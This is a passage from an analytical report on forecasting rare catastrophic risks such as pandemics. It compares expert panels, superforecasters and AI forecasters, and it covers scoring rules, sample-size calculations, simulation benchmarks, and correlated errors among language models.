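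Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, can mislead because it shows only how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, and it would be just as narrow if all of them were wrong.

### Who joins an expert panel

A panel's median depends on who agrees to take part. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. The organizers classed only 14 of the roughly 80 experts as specialists in biological risk, and eight of those 14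 were graduate students.

A panel's median forecast can depend heavily on who is recruited. In a hypothetical panel of 100, 42 members put a risk at 20% and the other 58 put it at 1%, so the median is 1% and the average is about 9%. If the organizers recruit 17 more people who share the first group's view, the median rises to 20%, even though nobody has learned anything about the risk.

Experts who fear pandemics may have chosen the field because they were already worried, but they may also have found good reasons to worry while studying it, so this selection effect alone doesn't justify discounting their views. Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they qualified by doing well on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right. Specialists are not always the most alarmed, either. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts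 named their top concerns, but 20th in severity, which only experts in each risk had rated.

The agency can check its panel by asking virologists who don't work on pandemic preparedness for their estimate. If they also say about 15%, selection is less likely to explain the epidemiologists' figure. If they say 3%, the agency should find out which facts the two groups disagree about before averaging their answers.

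### What experts supply besides a probability

A poor forecasting record is not enough reason to replace experts on the gravest risks, because they also have to work out how the event could happen. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, which have decades of incident records, with sophisticated biological attacks, which have almost never occurred. With so few past attacks to count, experts have to reason through each step an attacker would take and judge where the attempt would fail. The paper calls for biological-weapons experts and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity researchers, because each group knows about different steps. Like the Ebola specialists, they may also know things that nobody has published.

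Working through an attack in this way also shows officials what they could do. In the biological-risk study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The estimates may be badly calibrated, but they suggest that these two measures together would remove most of the added risk.

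Experts also know which questions to ask. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject. Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) therefore saw skilled forecasters as only a partial substitute for domain experts.

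The workshop also discussed using language models to stand in for experts. Some models' risk estimates correlate closely with those of human experts, which the participants found promising. But experts disagree so much that matching them doesn't show a model is accurate. A model that perfectly imitated the 17 virologists would have repeated their prediction that 30% of novices could do the laboratory work unaided.

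The health agency could put its epidemiologists' knowledge to better use by asking them for warning signs. Suppose they name a cluster of human cases with no contact with animals, give it a 20% chance of appearing in the next three months, and say that it would raise the risk of sustained spread from 15% to 50%. The figures then have to satisfy

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × r = 15%,

where r is the risk if no cluster appears. This gives r = 6.25%, so three quiet months should bring the epidemiologists down to about 6%, close to the volunteer crowd's 5%. If they still say 15%, they were wrong about the warning sign or have learned something else, and the agency can ask which. The AI forecaster can meanwhile estimate the chance of a cluster, which is the sort of short-term question on which it has a good record. Because these questions resolve within months, the agency would also begin to build the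 forecasting record that its epidemiologists lack.

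## Whether tournament skill carries over to rare and extreme events

The health agency's AI forecaster's track record comes from questions such as whether petrol would pass a certain price by April. A pandemic is far rarer and larger than most of those events. There is now some evidence on whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to rare and extreme events, but the usual scores are bad at detecting skill at forecasting them.

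### How many questions it takes to test a small probability

Suppose a certain kind of event happens 1% of the time. One forecaster correctly says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. Reporting p when the true probability is q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)². For the forecaster who says 0.1%, the difference is 0.009², or 0.000081 per question.

On a single question, the difference in scores varies far more than this average suggests. The forecaster who says 0.1% scores better by 0.000099 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.0179 if it does, a gap of 2(q − p), or 0.018. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), here 0.0995, so the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.018 × 0.0995 = 0.00179, about 22 times the average difference.

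Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the cost, the cost must be 2.80 times the resulting standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives

n = (2.80 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 3,800 questions.

With the logarithmic score, the expected cost of reporting p is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 0.0141,

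and the rest of the calculation is the same:

| For the forecaster who says 0.1% | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the event doesn't happen | 0.000099 | 0.0090 |
| Loss when it happens | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| Average cost per question | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions needed | 3,800 | 2,100 |

The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because it penalizes the surprise more heavily, but 2,100 is still far more than the 99 questions that the bots and the professionals both answered in spring 2026.

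Comparing average scores requires more events than necessary under either rule. The agency could instead take the events to which a forecaster gave a 0.1% chance and count how many happen. With 430 such events, the chance that three or more happen is about 1% if the true probability is 0.1%, but 80% if it is 1%.

The agency's own disagreement is wider and so easier to test. If the epidemiologists' 15% is right, it would take about 240 questions of the same kind to show that 2% is worse, or 240 years at one pandemic question a year. Asking about more countries helps less than it seems to, because these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions about bird flu in fifty countries are closer to one question if a single mutation would determine all the answers.

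### Rare events in worlds that researchers can replay

In a simulation, researchers can find out the true probability of an event. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute paper, used a city-building game called Micropolis, the strategy game Freeciv and an epidemic model called Starsim. The researchers paused each simulated world, gave language models a written report on it, and asked what would happen next. Then they ran the world forward about 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. If a plane crashes in 12 of 1,000 runs, the true probability is about 1.2%, and they can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single outcome.

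The study tested 24 models. The newest included Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6 or Gemini 4. In the city game, 940 questions were about events with a true probability of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%. More capable models overshot less, but answering 5% every time would have beaten all of them, although choosing 5% requires knowing that all the events are rare. In Freeciv, the models' average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%.

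The models could not search and mostly ran on their lowest reasoning setting, so a full AI forecaster may do better. The wording of the request also mattered. Eight models did more than twice as badly on rare events when they got one question at a time instead of fifty. In the one-question version, GPT-5 Mini answered with exactly 65%, the example figure in the instructions, about a quarter of the time.

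These results suggest that an uncorrected AI forecast for a rare event is more likely to be too high than too low. The correction that Alur and colleagues use would help by lowering a 10% forecast to about 2%. It would do harm if the true risk were 10%, and the agency can't observe the same situation repeatedly to find out.

Lee and colleagues found that in the city game, models that did well on ordinary questions mostly did well on rare events too, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two rankings. In Freeciv the correlation was −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first there on rare events and 22nd on ordinary questions, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd respectively. Models that gave low probabilities to everything did well on Freeciv's rare events and badly on the rest, so a high rank on rare events partly reflected that habit. A tournament record may therefore help predict how well a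 model forecasts rare events in one field but be misleading in another.

### Epidemics, prices and the upper tail

Yes-or-no questions also leave out how large an event becomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger asked 29 language models for ranges instead. For the number of cases on a future date, a model gave five figures that it estimated the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below.

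They scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which amounts to the sum of the Brier scores for "more than 1 case", "more than 2 cases" and so on. Suppose 500 people fall ill after one forecaster was certain of 1,000 cases and another was certain of a million. Both get the worst possible Brier score of 1 on whether there would be more than 600 cases, but their CRPS values are 500 and 999,500.

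The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Merrill and colleagues ranked them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and checked whether more capable models forecast better. In the main experiment, the models saw the first 60 days of 50 simulated epidemics, as plain numbers without a label. Cases were growing exponentially, and later an intervention made them fall. In a control experiment, the numbers grew in a straight line before a sudden drop. A positive correlation means that more capable models were more accurate:

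| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
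| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

More capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth and extended it further, so they missed by more when it stopped. When growth is linear, extending it never produces errors large enough for this to matter. The same is true of influenza, where forecasts overshot by a factor of only about three even for the fastest-growing historical epidemics.

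Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken, so a forecaster who expected growth to continue was bound to lose. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 outbreaks from every season between 1928 and 1962. But each forecast started while cases were rising towards a peak, and an agency watching a real outbreak couldn't know that the peak was still ahead.

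To separate the effects of size and training, they also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On the simulated epidemics, this training made errors at least ten times larger in 41% of series for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one.

Telling the models what the numbers were had mixed effects. Giving them the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation to +0.39, though they may have remembered the pandemic rather than forecast it. The same kind of label made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models asked directly about those countries recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

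The result reversed when Merrill and colleagues scored a single threshold. For Freeciv quantities that often decline, they converted the models' ranges into probabilities of exceeding the typical outcome. The correlation with capability on the same forecasts was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS. For measles, the Brier correlation was positive at every threshold they tried. A tournament of yes-or-no questions would therefore have ranked the more capable models higher despite their enormous errors.

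The models' forecasts were usually too low, so this result doesn't show that capable models generally exaggerate epidemics. In the measles test, 90% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead should have fallen below a figure the models gave, but only 21% did. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but their average scores were poor because they occasionally overshot by a huge amount. Three models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while some of the best were near 400. The correlation also depends heavily on three models from the company Mistral. Without them, the 16-week figure shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be chance.

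For the agency, the common error of forecasting half the actual number of measles cases may be more dangerous than forecasting more cases than the state has people. An official would notice the impossible number, but the low forecast looks reasonable and would leave hospitals short of beds.

Lee and colleagues' November tests suggest that the relationship with capability has changed. In the May paper, the correlation was −0.36 at 150 turns ahead in Freeciv. Among the newer panel, it was positive at every distance tested and +0.59 overall. In the Starsim epidemics, it was +0.75 when the report described the disease. The questions and scoring had also changed, so newer models may not fully explain the difference. The upper estimates were still too low. In Freeciv, 56% of outcomes at 150 turns exceeded a figure that at most 25% should have exceeded.

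### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting has many more extreme events to test on. The AI systems used there learn from decades of global weather data and predict temperature and wind on a grid. They are not language models, so their results apply to the agency's forecaster only by analogy.

In a comparison first released in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested three AI weather models against the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records fell and by how much. The errors grew with the size of the record, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that AI can't extrapolate beyond its training data.

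Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that explanation. The three models each produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. That average is almost always less extreme than a record. The researchers also tested four newer AI systems that produce many possible outcomes. These beat the physics-based equivalent on heat and cold records at almost every range from two to ten days, though their advantage was less consistent for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) likewise reports that such systems miss far fewer heat records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even the older kind of AI model mostly contained more information about extremes than the physics-based one once its forecasts had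 been recalibrated.

The choice of test cases also affected which type of model scored better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the events that broke records. When they scored every day with extra weight on extremes, the AI models generally did better. The physics-based model predicted more records, so it missed fewer but raised more false alarms, which a test restricted to actual records doesn't count.

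An agency that tested vendors only on COVID-19, the 2008 financial crisis and other famous disasters would give the best score to a forecaster who predicted disaster every year. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, the agency would also have to test vendors on years without disasters.

The weather results are encouraging because they show that a system trained on past data can forecast events more extreme than any in that data. But weather forecasters have two advantages that pandemic forecasters lack. The same physics produces a hot day and a record hot day, and records are broken somewhere on Earth all the time.

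### Tests on real outbreaks and wars

Some of the strongest results for epidemics come from systems that combine a language model with specialist ones. *EpiGuard* uses 12 weeks of case counts to forecast the next four. Its errors were on average about 10% smaller than the second-best method's on Chinese data and 14% smaller on American data. None of the specialist models it draws on was best everywhere, so having a system choose among them is somewhat useful.

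In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), a language model estimates how much contact people will have each week, and an ordinary epidemic model turns those estimates into a forecast. Its average error score for hospital admissions during a second wave was 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model with mobility data and between 3,047 and 4,148 for three statistical methods. The behaviour estimates were worst when the system had no information yet about coming policy changes. Both studies appear to use past outbreaks, so the language models' training data may have included information about how these ended. The CDC's flu contest, which Google's model led, is a live test, but seasonal flu is neither rare nor new.

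For armed conflict, an AI forecaster would have to compete with specialist systems such as VIEWS, which estimates the risk of violence for each cell of a map. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists two scores for the same VIEWS forecasts. The first, 0.95, is the chance that VIEWS gives a higher risk to a cell where conflict occurs than to one where it doesn't. The second, 0.28, means very roughly that a little over a quarter of its alarms are followed by conflict. When conflict is rare, a system can rank places very well and still raise mostly false alarms, so an agency should ask for both scores.

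Much of VIEWS's accuracy comes from data on where there has been fighting before. Adding conflict history to a simple baseline raised its ranking score from 0.63 to 0.89. Conflict history helps much less in predicting a war in a place that has been peaceful for decades, so new wars would be the better test for an AI forecaster. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) set up a comparison of language models with and without recent news in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East, but it used GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which are several generations old.

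### When the process changes

A forecaster's record from one set of conditions may no longer apply if the process behind the events changes. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift. The housing test gave the models five years of prices up to December 2005. Prices boomed throughout that period, so the price data alone could not show what a crash would look like.

An average score can hide this weakness. Suppose an AI forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 in calm periods and 0.35 in crises, while a human panel has 0.11 and 0.15. If 2% of the questions fall in a crisis, the AI averages 0.105 and the panel 0.111. The AI wins the tournament, but the agency would much rather have the panel in a crisis.

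Bird flu could produce a shift of this kind. The human cases so far come from a virus that spreads poorly between people. If it mutates to spread easily, the base rate from those cases will become nearly useless, and a forecaster that relies on it will react slowly.

The evidence on whether experts would do better in such conditions is mixed. Domain experts foresaw fast AI progress somewhat better than superforecasters did, but virologists did worst at predicting novices' laboratory results, and neither comparison included AI forecasters. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an earlier version of the simulation study, ten people forecast Freeciv outcomes, and their combined forecast did little better than spreading the probability evenly. They weren't specialists, so this mostly shows that the task is hard.

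The best argument for experts is indirect and comes from the Starsim test, where the textbook equations for an epidemic, started from the figures in the report, beat 17 of the 24 language models. The equations predict that an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, even if the data so far show only growth. Epidemiologists know this and may also be the first to learn that a virus has changed. But they have to notice that their usual equations no longer fit, and the agency has little reason to trust that they will if their forecasting record is poor. The agency could also have its AI forecaster run the equations.

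### Partial remedies

One remedy is to score the tail separately. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this by counting only the part of the CRPS beyond the previous record, on every day, whether or not a record fell. The agency could similarly score forecasts of more than 100, 1,000 and 10,000 human cases of bird flu. It would have to set these thresholds in advance and include the years in which nothing happened. Such a score would expose overshoots that a single threshold misses, but it can't make up for a lack of disasters. If no outbreak ever passes 1,000 cases, the two higher thresholds test only for false alarms.

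Forecasts of warning signs can be scored against more outcomes. By the same calculation as before, showing that a forecast of 10% is worse than a true probability of 20% takes about 500 independent questions, compared with 3,800 when the forecast is 0.1% and the true probability is 1%. Questions about clusters of human cases in many countries and for many viruses could reach 500 within a few years. But they would test only how well a forecaster predicts clusters, and one who does that very well could still be badly wrong about how often a cluster becomes a pandemic.

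Simulated worlds remove the wait for rare events. A thousand replays of a Micropolis city take under two minutes, and an event with a 1% chance will happen in about ten of them, enough to distinguish it from an event with a 0.1% chance. Developers could also train forecasters on such questions, though Lee and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether the improvement carries over to the real world. Their models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus's rankings but only 0.37 with ForecastBench's, and neither figure is specific to rare events. A simulator also includes only the kinds of disaster its designers thought of.

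Finally, the agency can check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, which doesn't require any outcomes. The probability of sustained spread within two years can't be lower than the probability within one, and a pandemic that kills a million people can't be more likely than a pandemic of any size. If forecasts fail these checks, at least one of them is wrong. They can also pass and still be inaccurate, as they would if a forecaster gave 0% for every event.

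In a similar check, Lee and colleagues told models that there was no new information and asked the same question again. The forecasts moved by 2.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer 96% of the time, while Kimi K2's forecasts moved by eight points on average. Forecasts near zero probably move less, but a shift of 2.7 points is almost as large as the gap between the AI forecaster's 2% and the volunteer crowd's 5%.

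## Errors that AI forecasters share

The health agency could check its AI forecaster's 2% by putting the same question to two competing systems. Answers of 2% and 3% would provide little reassurance if all three systems had learned from the same text and made the same mistake. The value of extra forecasts depends on their error correlation, the degree to which they are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. Some published figures for AI forecasters are worryingly high, although one of the most striking partly measures something else.

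### Why averaging works and when it stops

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. The variance of the average error combines n variances with n(n − 1) shared terms of size rσ²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

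If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/n. If they are correlated, the n forecasters reduce the variance only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Forecasters averaged | Effective number if r = 0.2 | Effective number if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
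| 3 | 2.14 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.29 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.30 |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for language models that answer questions. Beyond a certain number, adding models doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from questions that are difficult for all of them. Averaging also doesn't correct a shared bias. If every forecaster's estimates are five points too high, their average will be five points too high as well.

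### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models had no web search and gave only a probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each probability, so a 70% forecast has an error of +0.7 if the event doesn't happen and −0.3 if it does. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably memorized.

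Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one noisy forecaster. By the formula, they are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models. If Spiro is right, the agency's two extra AI forecasts add almost nothing.

However, errors measured this way are highly correlated even when the forecasters share no mistakes, because the same outcome goes into all of them. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely has a large error in the same direction. Suppose each question is about the toss of a fair coin, and each forecaster reports 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and the noise adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to each:

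r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.92.

These forecasters' judgments are independent, so three of them should count as three, but the formula would count them as 1.06. If forecasters all knew the exact probability, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because the outcome would be the only source of error. Spiro's 0.77 therefore indicates how much averaging would improve the models' Brier scores, but not how much their judgments overlap.

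A rough correction can use the Metaculus community's forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If about 0.084 of the error was unavoidable, subtracting that amount from both the models' total error variance and the part they share leaves a correlation of about 0.5. Three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth much more than two. The overlap is still large, but some of it may arise because the models lacked the same news, a gap that web search could reduce.

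Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from a 2014 study that used other questions. In the coin example, even people who answered 0% or 100% at random would make errors with a correlation of 0.5. The human figures presumably come from a different kind of question or a different measure of error, so they don't show that people are more independent than AI models.

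A fair comparison would require people and AI systems to answer the same questions on the same day, privately and with the same information. The outcomes would then affect both groups' correlations. Researchers should also measure how people's errors correlate with AI systems' errors, because the agency needs to know whether its epidemiologists would catch the AI's mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses data close to what is needed, 181 ForecastBench questions with forecasts from both skilled people and language models. But some of ForecastBench's models are given market prices, which would make their forecasts agree. Metaculus's professional forecasters answered the same questions as the bots, but they could read one another's forecasts. Simulated worlds would give a cleaner test, because researchers could subtract the true probability from each forecast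 instead of the outcome.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By early 2023 the community's forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but no more than their general movement toward the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this result is weak evidence that the errors had not spread. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the study's own figures an 80% chance of detection would take about 1,300. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT was about two months old at the time of the later forecasts, and none of the three models in the study existed yet.

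Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the chance of events in the same topics as the models. For technology, both overestimated it by 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text, which is plausible. But the comparison covers only five topics, and it also depends on outcomes that people and models shared. If unusually few of the 16 older technology questions resolved Yes, both would look too optimistic.

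### How much agreement is too much

Multiple-choice questions help separate shared errors from the effect of a shared outcome, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards that test general knowledge. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

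On exam questions, models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the three most accurate systems may therefore get systems whose errors overlap more than if it had chosen three at random. Models might share fewer errors, or more, when they forecast than when they answer exam questions.

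Random guessing is also a low standard for comparison. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, students who have never met will choose it too. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expected. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.)

A simple baseline for how often two models will both be right or both be wrong uses only each model's overall accuracy. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so the baseline gives a match on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²). If their errors are independent among easy questions and among hard ones, they will still match on 70%, and the extra agreement comes entirely from the mix of difficulty.

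Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot they all share looks like a set of hard questions. Jo and colleagues found hardly any excess correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone. It emerged as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

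This dispute affects what the agency can do about the errors its three AI forecasters share, though not how often all three would be wrong. If they miss the pandemic because they learned from the same articles, an epidemiologist with other sources might catch it, but paying for a human panel won't help if nobody could have seen it coming. The agency would therefore learn most from comparing the forecasters' errors with those of the people it might consult instead.

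### When combining AI forecasts helps

The agency can measure how much its AI forecasters disagree without waiting for any outcomes. For squared error, disagreement determines exactly how much averaging helps:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If two systems forecast 10% and 30% and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.05, while the squared error of their average forecast, 20%, is 0.04. The gain of 0.01 is the square of each forecast's 0.10 distance from the average, so it is the same if the event happens. For the agency's forecasts of 2%, 2% and 3%, the gain from averaging is only about 0.00002. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, because adding a system that answers at random would increase disagreement but increase the systems' average error even more.

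In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic looked for the best way to allocate five forecasts per question across five models, all with the same program around them. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's second tournament of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more.

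Of the 101 combinations the researchers tried, the best used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. These figures are rough, since the researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals. According to Metaculus, the best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament also included Grok, because its forecasts had a low correlation with the other models'.

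A weaker model can improve a stronger one if their errors differ enough. Suppose the weaker model's errors are typically 30% larger. A plain average of the two beats the stronger model alone only if

(1 + 1.3² + 2 × 1.3 × r) / 4 < 1,

which requires an error correlation below about 0.50. With the best possible weights instead of equal ones, the weaker model helps at any correlation below 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

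Researchers can estimate such weights from past questions. Douven did this for 15 models using 160 older questions, then tested the result on 94 that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The weighted combinations beat every individual model and all the standard averages. A simple regression did about as well as a neural network, so the gain apparently came from choosing the weights rather than from using a more complex method. But the comparison forecasts were weak. Without web search, the commercial models' average had done worse than answering 50% every time, so part of the gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%.

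In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of weaker models on ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 forecasters, found the most accurate forecaster in each group, and combined the others in pairs, using weights learned from separate questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best individual forecaster, and in all 16, at least one pair came within 5% of that forecaster's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so some were likely to do well by luck, and an agency would have to pick its pair in advance. Adding a third or fourth model did not consistently help.

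Discussion among AI forecasters also seems to work better when the forecasters are different. In their survey of the field, Xu and colleagues report that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each participant different evidence helped prevent herding. The agency could give one system the veterinary reports on bird flu and another the hospital data, then compare their forecasts before they exchange evidence.

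### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

According to Wilson, a team of the ten best bots in the summer 2026 tournament scored −0.26 against the professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, too, performance declined as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

Some of the added bots must have been worse than the others, because shared errors alone can't explain this decline. The formula implies that adding equally good bots would always help at least slightly, however strongly their errors were correlated, so the score would level off but never fall. Metaculus also attributes the spring results to the addition of worse bots.

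But weak members alone can't explain the decline either. They must also have tended to err in the same direction. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median, which a few wild answers barely affect. If the errors of 264 mediocre bots were scattered evenly around the right answer, the median would be close to it.

The bots may have hedged. If the right forecast is 90% and a team says 70%, it scores 11.6 points lower on average than if it had said 90%, which is almost exactly the gap between the summer's large and small teams. Bots that miss the relevant news might all stay too close to 50%. Some bots may also have made the same mistakes because Metaculus ran more than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, most of them with the same prompt.

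Metaculus could test this explanation by forming teams of ten and of a hundred from the bots in the bottom half of the rankings. If the larger teams did no better, the weak bots' errors would be mostly shared. If they did much better, the errors would be largely independent, and the poor result for all 274 bots would need another explanation. Either result would give the agency a reason not to judge a vendor by the number of models it combines.

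### When many institutions use the same model

Shared errors become more serious when many institutions rely on the same model. Suppose ten countries' health agencies each miss 10% of emerging threats, and any agency that spots one warns the others. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given threat is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten instead follow one AI forecaster that also misses 10% of threats, they all miss the same 10%.

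Realistic cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a certain share of threats fools every agency, while the misses on all other threats are independent. With each agency's overall miss rate still at 10%, the results are:

| Threats that fool everyone | Correlation between two agencies' misses | Chance that all ten miss a threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 5% |
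| 10% | 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.18 makes it 200 million times more likely that all ten agencies miss the same risk than if their errors were independent. An agency that looked only at its own record would see a 10% miss rate however correlated the errors were. Each agency could sensibly switch to a popular AI forecaster that it judged as good as its current method, but if all ten did so, they would lose almost all the protection of having ten forecasters.

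Variety among models also produces more false alarms. If each of the ten agencies raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless outbreaks and their errors are independent, at least one agency will raise an alarm for about 65% of those outbreaks. If all ten use the same model, the figure is only 10%. Variety is therefore most valuable when missing a threat is much worse than investigating a false alarm, as it is for a possible pandemic.

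Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants whom a language model ranked highest. If the rankings had been random, all 20 firms would have rejected only about 0.3% of applicants. When each firm picked its language model at random, all 20 rejected about 20%. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and competent human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them. Still, using different models didn't give applicants 20 independent chances.

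Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why running a learning procedure again sometimes fails to correct errors. Some errors come from randomness in the procedure, and another run may avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data. If a rare group is missing from the training sample, every model trained on that sample may get the group's members wrong, and only more data will help. The proofs concern programs that sort cases into categories, but the distinction also applies to the agency's AI forecaster. Running it ten times can make up for one unlucky search, but can't supply a fact about a new virus that is missing from both the training text and the web.

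### Human herding and shared training

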